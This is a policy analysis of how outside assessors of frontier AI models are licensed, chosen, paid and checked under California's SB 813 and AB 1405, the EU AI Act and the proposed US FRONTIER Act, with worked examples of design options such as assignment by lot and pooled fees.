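No developer has to hire an IVO, so a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to commission one. An IVO sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence, but the law doesn't require the IVO to tell them what it found at any developer.

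### The shield against lawsuits that didn't survive

The first version of SB 813 would have had California's attorney general designate private certifiers, and it would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, described the bill as giving civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. The legislature's digest of a 2025 version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), calls the protection a rebuttable presumption. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have assumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

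Such a shield makes a lenient assessor more valuable. If a certificate cut a developer's expected damages by $50m a year, the developer would care far more about finding an assessor willing to issue it than about the fee.

Lawmakers removed the presumption. Under the final text, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can still show a court its clean audit, but the victim can argue that the developer picked a lenient auditor.

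### Compulsory registration without routine inspection

The second California law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether an AI system's internal controls meet the requirements of state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit must be registered with the Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law doesn't require any developer to have an audit.

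Registration is a weaker check than a licence because the auditor doesn't have to pass a test of competence. The auditor pays an annual fee and supplies information about its services, accreditations and procedures. It must also use recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist.

The independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. An AI auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone to the audit who worked for the client on the matters under audit in the previous 12 months.

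The rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients became weaker during drafting. Earlier versions barred such moves for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start talks the day after it ends. This matters because people often move between AI developers and their assessors.

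The auditor gives its report to the client and must describe any gaps in the evidence or access it received. The state doesn't automatically get a copy. Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor. The agency may then investigate and, after giving the auditor a chance to respond or correct the problem, remove it from the registry. The law protects an auditor's employees who report violations. But it doesn't provide for routine inspections, and a client that received a lenient report has no reason to report the auditor.

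Accountants and accounting firms can follow their profession's rules instead of AB 1405's independence standards. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of the law as premature because no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors, according to the hearing-summary site Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its objection also applies to the final law. When there is no single standard, a developer can choose an auditor whose method it expects to pass.

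### Disclosure laws and a pilot

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. Neither law requires a developer to hire one. The public can see if a developer uses no outside assessors, but a developer can also comply by describing a few days of specialist help.

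Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut enacted SB 5, a broad AI law that includes a pilot of verification organisations, even though a technology trade group had asked for a veto. The pilot could show how much it matters who chooses the assessor, if the state assigns assessors to some participants and lets others choose their own.

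### Notified bodies and outside evaluators in Europe

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses notified bodies, as the law on medical devices does, but most AI systems don't need one. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system. Providers of high-risk biometric systems must involve a notified body if they don't fully apply the relevant official standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through the procedure that already exists for that product.

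Where the EU AI Act requires a notified body, the provider may choose any qualified one. But for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the provider can't look for a lenient one.

Notified bodies don't certify general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. The Act requires providers of the most capable of these models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before it goes on the market, in addition to testing it themselves.

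The code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception accounts for the scarcity of qualified evaluators, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered too little time or access.

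Unlike the code, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The Commission can demand access to the model, including through its source code. It may use this power when the developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a serious risk to the Union. Because the Commission appoints the experts, the developer can't reward or punish them through its choice of assessor next time. But these evaluations are occasional, and a developer whose models the Commission never evaluates will face only assessors it chose itself.

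### Two assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of outside assessment. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led its introduction on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its requirements would grow with the company's size.

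A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Every year it must hire an auditor to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the safety measures are good enough.

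A developer's framework might promise to test each new model with ten questions about biological weapons. If the developer asks all ten, the compliance auditor should report that the developer kept its promise. The IVO has to decide whether ten questions can reveal the danger.

The compliance auditor needs no licence, but it must have relevant experience. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. These bans appear in the clause on compliance audits and don't expressly cover IVOs. For IVOs, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding.

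An applicant for an IVO licence would have to demonstrate independence from the whole AI industry, not just from its clients. This test would be hard to meet for an IVO that gets all its fees from AI developers, because it depends on the industry for its income. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much of that income a licensed IVO may receive, and whether free computing credits, which METR accepts, count as industry support.

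### Reports that go straight to the government

The FRONTIER Act gives an IVO much stronger rights than today's invited evaluators have. The developer must promptly provide the unredacted records, system access and staff interviews that the assessment reasonably requires. The developer may impose narrow security rules, but the IVO must describe any important limits on its access in the report. A developer that withholds access can be fined up to $1m for each day of the violation.

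At least once every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad report from the Under Secretary. But the bill doesn't forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, so the IVO could still soften its wording during that exchange, as METR and Redwood did to some extent in their investigation at OpenAI.

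The developer has 14 days after receiving the report to explain how it will respond to the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Under Secretary can review redactions that federal or state officials consider too broad.

If an IVO discovers that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model.

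The compliance auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the government. The developer therefore sees the audit before officials do.

An IVO's criticism doesn't stop a release by itself, and the bill doesn't require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The IVO therefore has less power than a notified body, which can keep a medical device off the market by refusing a certificate. The IVO may also be easier to keep independent, because a developer has less to gain from changing a verdict it can ignore.

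### How an IVO could lose its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that the IVO misrepresented its methods, lost its independence or seriously departed from its plan. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if the IVO's methods have become obsolete, or if models the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk.

An IVO has a defence in the last case if it can show that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's failure to make them caused the problem. This gives the IVO a good reason to put criticism in writing. It may also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, as financial auditors may do when they expect an inspection.

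The standard for adequate protection is difficult to apply. A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts from the same safety tests if one expects the model to speed up medical research by years and the other expects little benefit. Such disagreement lets a developer choose the more favourable assessor and makes it harder for the government to prove that an IVO was wrong.

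The Under Secretary can order further assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would serve as a back-check. The order can require the developer to obtain the new assessment or "a licensed IVO" to prepare one. If that phrase covers IVOs the developer hasn't hired, the government could choose the second assessor. The bill doesn't make clear whether the phrase covers them or who would pay.

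How strongly the threat of losing a licence deters an IVO also depends on how many clients it has. In the invented example, each client is worth $1.60m to its assessor, and an adverse report has an expected cost of $0.64m. An IVO with 50 such clients would lose $80m with its licence, so even a 0.8% chance of revocation would make a false pass unprofitable. An IVO with three clients would lose only $4.8m, so the chance would have to exceed 13% to have the same effect. The three-client case is more realistic, because the FRONTIER Act would require only a few very large developers to hire IVOs.

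### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill protects an IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, if the IVO held a licence at the time. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. Under that definition, carelessness and even recklessness don't count as wilful misconduct.

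A victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim also couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the court had ruled on an early request to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the law and official guidance would have a complete defence.

The exception covers only physical harm, so a company that lost $2 billion of property would have no claim against the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately hidden the danger. US financial auditors have much less protection, because investors can sue them for recklessness. The FRONTIER Act also sets high fines for developers but none for IVOs. An IVO that knowingly lied to the government might still break general criminal law.

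Some protection is reasonable, because the risk of bankruptcy could keep competent assessors out of the market. But a cap on damages, like Germany's cap for auditors, would be better than near-total immunity. An IVO liable for up to $20m would still have a reason to be careful and could probably buy insurance. The clause protects only the IVO, so a victim could still try to sue the developer.

### What the bill leaves undecided

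Sections 3 to 7, which contain the rules on assessors, don't regulate an IVO's fee or limit how long it may serve a developer. They also give the government no power to assign the regular IVO and no say in its dismissal. A developer could therefore replace an IVO after a critical report, or decline to renew its contract. The government would notice, because the developer must name its IVO in its own report after each assessment, but the developer wouldn't have to explain the change.

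The Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest could fill some of these gaps, for example by limiting how long an IVO can work for one client or how much of its income can come from that client. Europe's 15% threshold for financial auditors would be hard to copy, because an IVO with six equally large clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. A rule that stopped developers from choosing their IVO would be more open to challenge, because the bill requires the developer to "retain" the IVO.

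Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) within a year after an IVO with room for a client is first licensed. If only one or two IVOs are ready, developers will have little choice and the IVOs will be hard to replace. This scarcity may at first protect the IVOs from pressure, as it may have protected Europe's notified bodies.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence from the AI industry and the barriers to entering the market. Its recommendations could lead Congress to add rules on selection or tenure. The office would need to know why developers changed IVOs, but the bill doesn't require anyone to collect that information.

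### The argument for competing verifiers

Supporters think competition will help assessment keep up with the technology. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, argues that fixed rules would soon become outdated, whereas competing IVOs could improve their methods and the government could revoke the licences of those whose work failed in practice. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that bill, so Fathom has shaped both the state and federal versions of the model.

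In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argues more generally that the bill would protect the public, give developers clear rules and concentrate oversight on the largest companies.

The main criticism is that developers choose which of the competing IVOs to hire. The LawAI essay that recommends compulsory insurance objects to letting developers hire their own assessors, even licensed ones. An IVO can attract clients by offering better tests or easier ones, and New York's garages seem to have attracted customers with easier tests.

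Fathom's answer, the threat of revoking an IVO's license, is weak because catastrophes are rare and an IVO could be lenient for years before one occurred. IVOs could also compete over methods without competing for clients. An authority could license several IVOs, let each develop its own tests and then assign them to developers.

The government could suspend a model only when a catastrophe was imminent, and Fathom itself would like it to have tools for making companies fix weaknesses earlier. Those tools would make the IVO's findings more useful to the government, but they would also give developers a stronger reason to choose an IVO that finds little.

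### How the laws compare with older regimes

The table shows each text's rules for the six decisions. "No rule" means the text leaves the matter to the contract or to later regulations.

| Assessor | Who licenses it | Who selects it | Who sets and pays the fee | Who can dismiss it, and when | To whom it reports | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVO, California SB 813 | State agency, by optional designation | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer pays market rate, not tied to result | No rule | No rule for findings; agency and legislature learn its methods | Agency, which can end the designation |
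| AI auditor, California AB 1405 | State agency, by compulsory registration from 2029 | Client | Client pays a reasonable amount | No rule | Client | Agency, after a complaint |
| Compliance auditor, FRONTIER Act | Nobody | Developer | Developer pays; not tied to result | No rule | Developer, then government and public | No routine check |
| IVO, FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary | Developer | No rule | No rule | Government and developer at once | Under Secretary, who can order repeat assessments |
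| Notified body, EU AI Act | Member state | Provider, except for police and migration uses | Provider pays | Provider, by the terms of the contract | Provider, with notice of certificates to authorities | National authority |
| Outside evaluator, EU code of practice | Nobody | Developer | No rule | No rule | Developer, which passes available reports to the Commission | No routine check |
| Expert appointed under EU AI Act | Commission chooses; no licence | Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission |

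AB 1405 most closely resembles the registration of US financial auditors, but it has no equivalent of the PCAOB's inspections. SB 813 resembles accreditation because it recognises assessors' competence without requiring anyone to use a recognised assessor. The AI Act extends the notified-body system that Europe already uses for medical devices.

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit resembles a yearly financial audit. The IVO, like a European notified body for medical devices, holds a public licence and is chosen by its client. Its report goes to a public authority, as in the FDA's third-party review programme for medical devices, but the Secretary of Commerce would step in only if the danger were imminent.

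The Commission's power to appoint experts is the nearest equivalent to South Korea's regulator assignment, but the Commission needs a specific reason to use it and can't do so on a fixed schedule. None of the texts in the table provides for paying private assessors from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows only that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. Trahan released an outline of a revised version in November, but Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not appeared by the end of that month. The clauses on IVOs could therefore still change.

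The July text of the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targeted. Under the revised outline, state laws that protect the public more strongly would survive. A state might then be able to assign IVOs to developers itself, which the July text would probably have prevented.

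Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, rules on frontier models have support in both parties, but their scope and timing are uncertain because a Republican president can still veto them.

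## Designing the appointment of assessors for frontier AI

South Korea and Gujarat both had many assessed firms and dozens of assessors when their authorities took over choosing the assessors. Frontier AI has few of either, so if their rules were copied unchanged, a random draw might have only two assessors to pick from.

### What differs from older sectors

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and finds no meaningful pool of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred specialists work full-time in outside safety assessment. METR had 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

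The methods for evaluating frontier AI are also unsettled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. An authority may therefore struggle to tell a lenient assessor from one who uses a different method.

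Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

Independence is a reason to have many assessors, but each additional one is another place from which a developer's secrets could leak.

Specialists' ties to developers are also hard to cut. Former employees who own shares often can't sell them at short notice, because many of the companies are private.

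### Six developers and five assessors

Limits on the share of an assessor's income that comes from one client can be hard to meet in a market with few clients. Suppose that six developers each need one assessor and five organisations are qualified to do the work. Each assessor would have 1.2 clients on average, so one client would provide about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of an average assessor's income from frontier work. That is far above Europe's 15% threshold for financial auditors, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

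Suppose that past ties bar each of the five assessors from assessing two of the six developers. Each developer then loses about 1.7 assessors on average, which leaves 3.3 eligible. When it has to replace one of them, it has an average of 2.3 candidates.

Rotation does little for independence in a market with few assessors if developers choose among them. With three-year terms, a developer that used all its eligible assessors in turn could rehire the first after six or nine years, so a departing assessor would still have a reason to please it. Random assignment would be fairly predictable, since most developers would have only two possible successors.

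The averages also assume that ties are spread evenly. If all five assessors had ties to the same two developers, those two would have no eligible assessor, and the other four developers could use any of the five. Ties probably cluster at the oldest and largest companies, which have the most former employees.

Increasing the number of assessors to nine would solve the shortage of eligible assessors, since each developer would have six, and five candidates for a replacement. But it would worsen competition for business, because nine assessors would be competing for six clients. The table shows three other changes.

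| Change to the market | Eligible assessors per developer | Candidates to replace one | One client's share of an assessor's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 2.3 | 83% |
| Two public assessors without ties join and take two developers | 5.3 | 4.3 | 100%, and one private assessor has no client |
| Each assessor earns 60% of its income elsewhere | 3.3 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Two assessors share each developer, and ties bar individuals instead of organisations | 5 | 3 | 42% |

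Public assessors widen the choice most, but they take work from private ones. Other income helps an assessor if it comes from customers such as banks and hospitals that want their AI systems tested, rather than from the developers' business partners. Combining other income with shared assessments would bring one client's share of an assessor's income down to about 17%.

If people with ties to the developer are barred from leading an assessment, they can still help on a team led by someone without ties. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer's recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. They recognise that a subcontractor could then do all the real work while someone else is named as lead auditor, and think that requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings may help.

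The real market for assessors is at least as tight as the invented one. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR works inside Anthropic and is also one of four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

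### Licences for a small field

Europe licenses notified bodies for particular types of device, and a similar rule could apply to AI assessors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the government accredit assessors separately for each area of risk. A small group of biologists could then assess biological risks without having to show that it understands cyberattacks, which would bring in more assessors.

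Brundage and colleagues want tiered accreditation for individuals and organisations, with training for academics who already have many of the technical skills. They would put a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, in charge of standards and discipline. Several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that no single government or industry could capture it. The SEC recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, which supports the case for having several governments appoint the board.

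A licence can also restrict financial ties. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in the developer they assess and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. METR and other evaluators agree on standards through the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, calls for excluding assessors that have other significant business with frontier developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, Anthropic's business partner, would have trouble meeting that condition.

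A ban on other business with the developer and a limit on fee income would restrict different assessors. Accenture is too large to depend on any developer's fee, while a small specialist may have no other business with a developer and still need its fee to survive. The ban would also favour the specialist evaluators whose leaders signed the letter, although the Enron case is a good reason to have one.

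The threat of losing a licence is even weaker here than for the IVO with three clients in the earlier invented example. With only 1.2 clients to lose, an assessor would profit from a false pass unless the chance of revocation exceeded 33%. An authority with only five assessors would also hesitate to close one. It could more credibly threaten to suspend the individuals responsible or withdraw the licence for one area of risk.

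The authority could test whether its licences guarantee anything by giving two licensed assessors the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions this way. If assessors often disagreed, a developer free to choose among them could look for one who would give the verdict it wanted.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Of the possible remedies, the evidence from Korea and Gujarat most strongly supports having a public authority assign assessors. Even when the assignments are predictable, this removes the developer's power to reward leniency. An assessor may expect to assess the same developer again in six years, but it gains nothing by pleasing the developer if the authority decides who returns.

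As in Korea, a right to reject an assessor gives the developer back some of the choice. With only two candidates, it raises the developer's chance of getting its preferred assessor from 50% to 100%. The authority should therefore require evidence for each objection and publish how many it accepts. If most of the accepted objections concern the assessors with the most critical findings, developers are in effect choosing their assessors again.

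The authority that appoints assessors may favour some companies over others. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. An administration that did this could also assign a harsh assessor to a company it disliked. Choosing assessors by public lottery would make this harder.

The government could also do some of the assessment itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market.

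They derive three steps from this. The designer judges how critical an audit is, asks who could efficiently acquire the necessary staff and access, and then matches the task to an assessor. For AI, they would have public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that require access to a model's inner workings. Private assessors under public oversight could examine governance and most security practices, and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

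This division makes sense for secrecy, but the comparison describes what governments do, not whether it works. It counts aviation as a case of high public involvement, even though the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

ARI would have the government examine every developer from the start, because no healthy market of private assessors exists. Like the FRONTIER Act, its plan separates whether a developer complies with its own safety framework from whether that framework is adequate. The government would always judge adequacy itself. Compliance checks could move to private assessors in three phases, separately for each area of risk and only after an official had certified that there were enough assessors.

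| Phase | Who examines compliance |
|---|---|
| One | Government alone |
| Two | Government and one accredited assessor that the developer selects |
| Three | One accredited assessor that the developer selects and one that the government assigns |

The government would conduct some of the examinations in every phase, so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the private assessors. ARI thinks the government can maintain this expertise but probably can't conduct enough examinations as the number of developers and models grows.

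Phase three would be a useful experiment as well as a safeguard, because two assessors would examine the same developer. ARI wants any marked difference between their findings to prompt a review. If the assessors that developers select repeatedly found fewer problems than the assigned ones, the authority would have direct evidence of leniency.

Five assessors are too few for a system in which the developer picks one assessor and the government assigns another. A developer would have an average of 3.3 eligible assessors, so the government would choose from 2.3 after the developer had picked one. If both assessors later had to leave at the same time, 1.3 candidates would remain for two places. Replacing them one at a time would help, but the government would often have only one candidate to assign.

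### A fund with six contributors

Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic said the money should come from a common pool or the government, but neither funds such work yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund to which each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10m to $50m. The fund would both select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. Koivula and Tlaie argue that donations have helped fill the funding gap but are too unpredictable to support a growing field.

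Under one proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would gather a fund's first members and provide its first money. That could start the fund quickly, but the assessed firms would influence its founding rules and could leave it later. ARI's version is stronger because developers' fees would have to pass through a fund that the regulator runs. Brundage and colleagues list pools, levies and payment by insurers as alternatives, but recommend none because there is so little evidence about how each would work.

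If each of the six hypothetical developers spent $40bn a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $120m. Six assessments at $12m each would use $72m, leaving $48m for back-checks, administration and training new assessors. The levy should also cover spending on rented computers, or a developer could pay less by renting instead of building.

The fund should also buy the computing time that assessors need. Otherwise they would still depend on free credits from developers, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents. Credits, grants or consulting contracts that bypass the fund would be an early sign of failure. Another would be a developer paying late or lobbying for a smaller levy after a critical report.

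### Fixed terms and future jobs

An assessor needs a term long enough to learn how a developer works. Three years is long enough to do this and to compare what the developer promised for one model with what it did for the next. With staggered start dates, two of the six developers would change assessor each year. During the term, only the authority should be able to dismiss the assessor, and only for a stated reason.

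A developer can push out an assessor without dismissing it, for example by delaying documents or leaving it out of meetings. The law should treat such obstruction as a violation. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. The signatories of the Forum's letter also want protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues would bar developers from suspending the accounts of assessors who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

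Fixed terms don't stop an assessor's staff from hoping for jobs with the developer. Khan considers movement between developers and assessors almost unavoidable, and therefore wants cooling-off periods and rules on when people must withdraw from a case. ARI would apply such limits to government examiners too.

Few young researchers would join an assessor if they were then barred from working for any of the six developers for two years. A ban that covered only the developers they had recently assessed would leave at least four of the six open to them. The authority could count how many people later joined a developer they had assessed, and check whether their last reports were unusually mild.

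### Reports the developer can't hold back

The assessor should send its first complete draft to the authority and the developer at the same time. The developer could still correct factual errors, but the authority would see what had changed between the draft and the final report. If criticism regularly became milder without new evidence, the assessor would be yielding to pressure from the developer.

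Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator. The public would get a standard summary, and arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions until a standard-setting body existed. The Forum's signatories want evaluators to have direct contact with the board and be able to disclose how their conclusions differ from those of other evaluators or company staff.

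A short public summary can make a superficial assessment look thorough. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, assessors rely heavily on what the developer tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second level, assessors get more confidential information and examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, assessors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A law that requires an assessment should specify the level, because developers could otherwise choose the lowest.

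The report should also name the model version and safeguards it covers, and it should lapse if they change significantly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This gives both sides a clear question, but a developer could avoid making claims it expects the assessor to disprove. The assessor therefore needs the right to add questions.

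### Repeating part of every assessment

With six assessments a year, repeating one in five, as Gujarat did with its readings, would mean checking about one developer. It would be better to repeat some tests from every assessment. Suppose an assessor runs 50 tests on a model and falsifies five. If the authority repeats ten at random, the chance that it includes at least one of the five is

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41) ≈ 69%.

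If one whole assessment in five were repeated instead, the chance of catching the same assessor would be 20%. The developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the tested model so that an update could not explain a different result.

Rival assessors are poor candidates for checking each other's reports. An assessor may hope to win the other's client, or may go easy on the other because their roles will soon be reversed. A government institute or university teams could do the checking, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

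The authority could also check an assessor's judgement by occasionally having a separate auditor with the same access redo an entire audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. If the two reach different judgements, the authority should examine their reasoning rather than treat the difference as proof of misconduct. Checks are probably failing if they never find an error, or if the errors they find nearly always favour the developer.

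ARI would increase private assessors' liability as more depends on their work. Assessors would have some legal protection while the government examines the same area, which might encourage new ones to enter the market. That protection would shrink once their work became the main check on a developer.

### Three complete arrangements

A designer can combine these choices in many ways. The table compares three arrangements, in which the developer chooses its assessor, an assessor is assigned to the developer, or the government examines the developer directly.

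| Decision | Developer choice with back-checks | Government assignment with pooled fees | Government examination with private help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the assessor | Public authority | Public authority, by area of risk | Law gives an agency the task; agency vets its contractors |
| Who selects it | Developer, from the licensed list | Authority, by lot among those without ties | Agency, which hires individual specialists |
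| Who sets and pays the fee | Developer negotiates and pays | Authority sets the fee; levy pays | Agency pays its staff and contractors from taxes or a levy |
| Who can dismiss it, and when | Developer, when a fixed term ends | Authority, for a stated reason | Agency can drop a contractor; developer has no say |
| To whom it reports | Authority and developer at once | Authority and developer at once | Agency, then developer and public |
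| Who checks its work | Authority, by repeating part of every assessment | Authority, by repeating part of every assessment | A body outside the agency |

Letting developers choose their assessors, with back-checks on the assessors' work, needs the fewest new powers. Developers could match assessors to their products and use organisations they trust with secrets. Back-checks would deter an assessor from inventing a test result but would do much less to prevent a narrow scope or a generous judgement. An assessor that gets 83% of its frontier income from one client can most easily favour that client in these two ways. This arrangement would suit routine tests with agreed methods, but frontier AI still has few of them.

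Assigning assessors and paying them from pooled fees directly addresses their dependence on the developer, which would control neither their income nor their next appointment. But this needs enough assessors in each area of risk and an authority that resists pressure from both developers and politicians. If past ties stay as common as in the invented market, a pool of six assessors would give each developer three possible replacements for its current one. Each assessor would have only one client, so the fund would also have to pay for other work, such as developing tests or rechecking universities' results.

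Direct examination by government avoids the problem of choosing among a handful of assessors. Khan argues that governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many assessments to handle themselves, and five developers are unlikely to create that many. A government-run system could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent, though Khan accepts that a mixed system may make sense as the number of models grows.

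The main difficulty is finding enough staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies may need hundreds of people, and up to a dozen to gather evidence on a single threat. ARI lists five areas of risk, so examining six developers in all five at the same time could take up to 360 people (6 × 5 × 12), about as many specialists as the whole field had in early 2026. Moving teams from one developer to the next would require fewer people, but developers would have to wait their turn.

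Delay could make the examination meaningless. Under a federal plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, because otherwise models are most likely to be released before their evaluation is finished when the agency is busiest. Flexible hiring rules would help the agency recruit quickly, but it would still pay less than industry.

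A single public examiner can also make the same mistake with all six developers, and its managers may overrule its staff, as FAA managers did with the team overseeing Boeing. An outside body should therefore repeat some of the examiner's tests and be able to read the examiner's staff's original findings. A foreign AI institute could do this for models that both governments are allowed to examine.

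In the invented market, direct examination by the agency is the best starting point for dangerous capabilities and other tests that need access to a model's inner workings. The agency could hire specialists from all five organisations and bar anyone with ties to a developer from examining it. It could then begin assigning assessors to developers one area at a time, starting with governance and security practices, where more assessors already have the relevant skills.

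A legislature that insists on letting developers choose their assessors could still let the authority assign a second assessor to two of the six developers, drawn by lot each year. After three years, the authority would have six pairs of reports to compare in judging whether developers had been choosing lenient assessors.
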